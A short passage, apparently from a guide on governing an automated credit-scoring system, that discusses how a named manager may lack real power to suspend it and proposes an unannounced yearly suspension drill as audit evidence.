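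Finally, an organisation may give someone a duty without the power to carry it out. If the bank's supplier can change the scoring model without asking, the named person may have to answer for limits that no longer work. Even a manager who is entitled to suspend the system may face strong pressure not to, because suspending it keeps applicants waiting. The bank could test this with an unannounced drill once a year, in which the manager has to suspend the system for an hour and the bank records how long the manager takes to do so and who tries to prevent it. An auditor would learn more from that record than from a policy stating that the manager has the authority.
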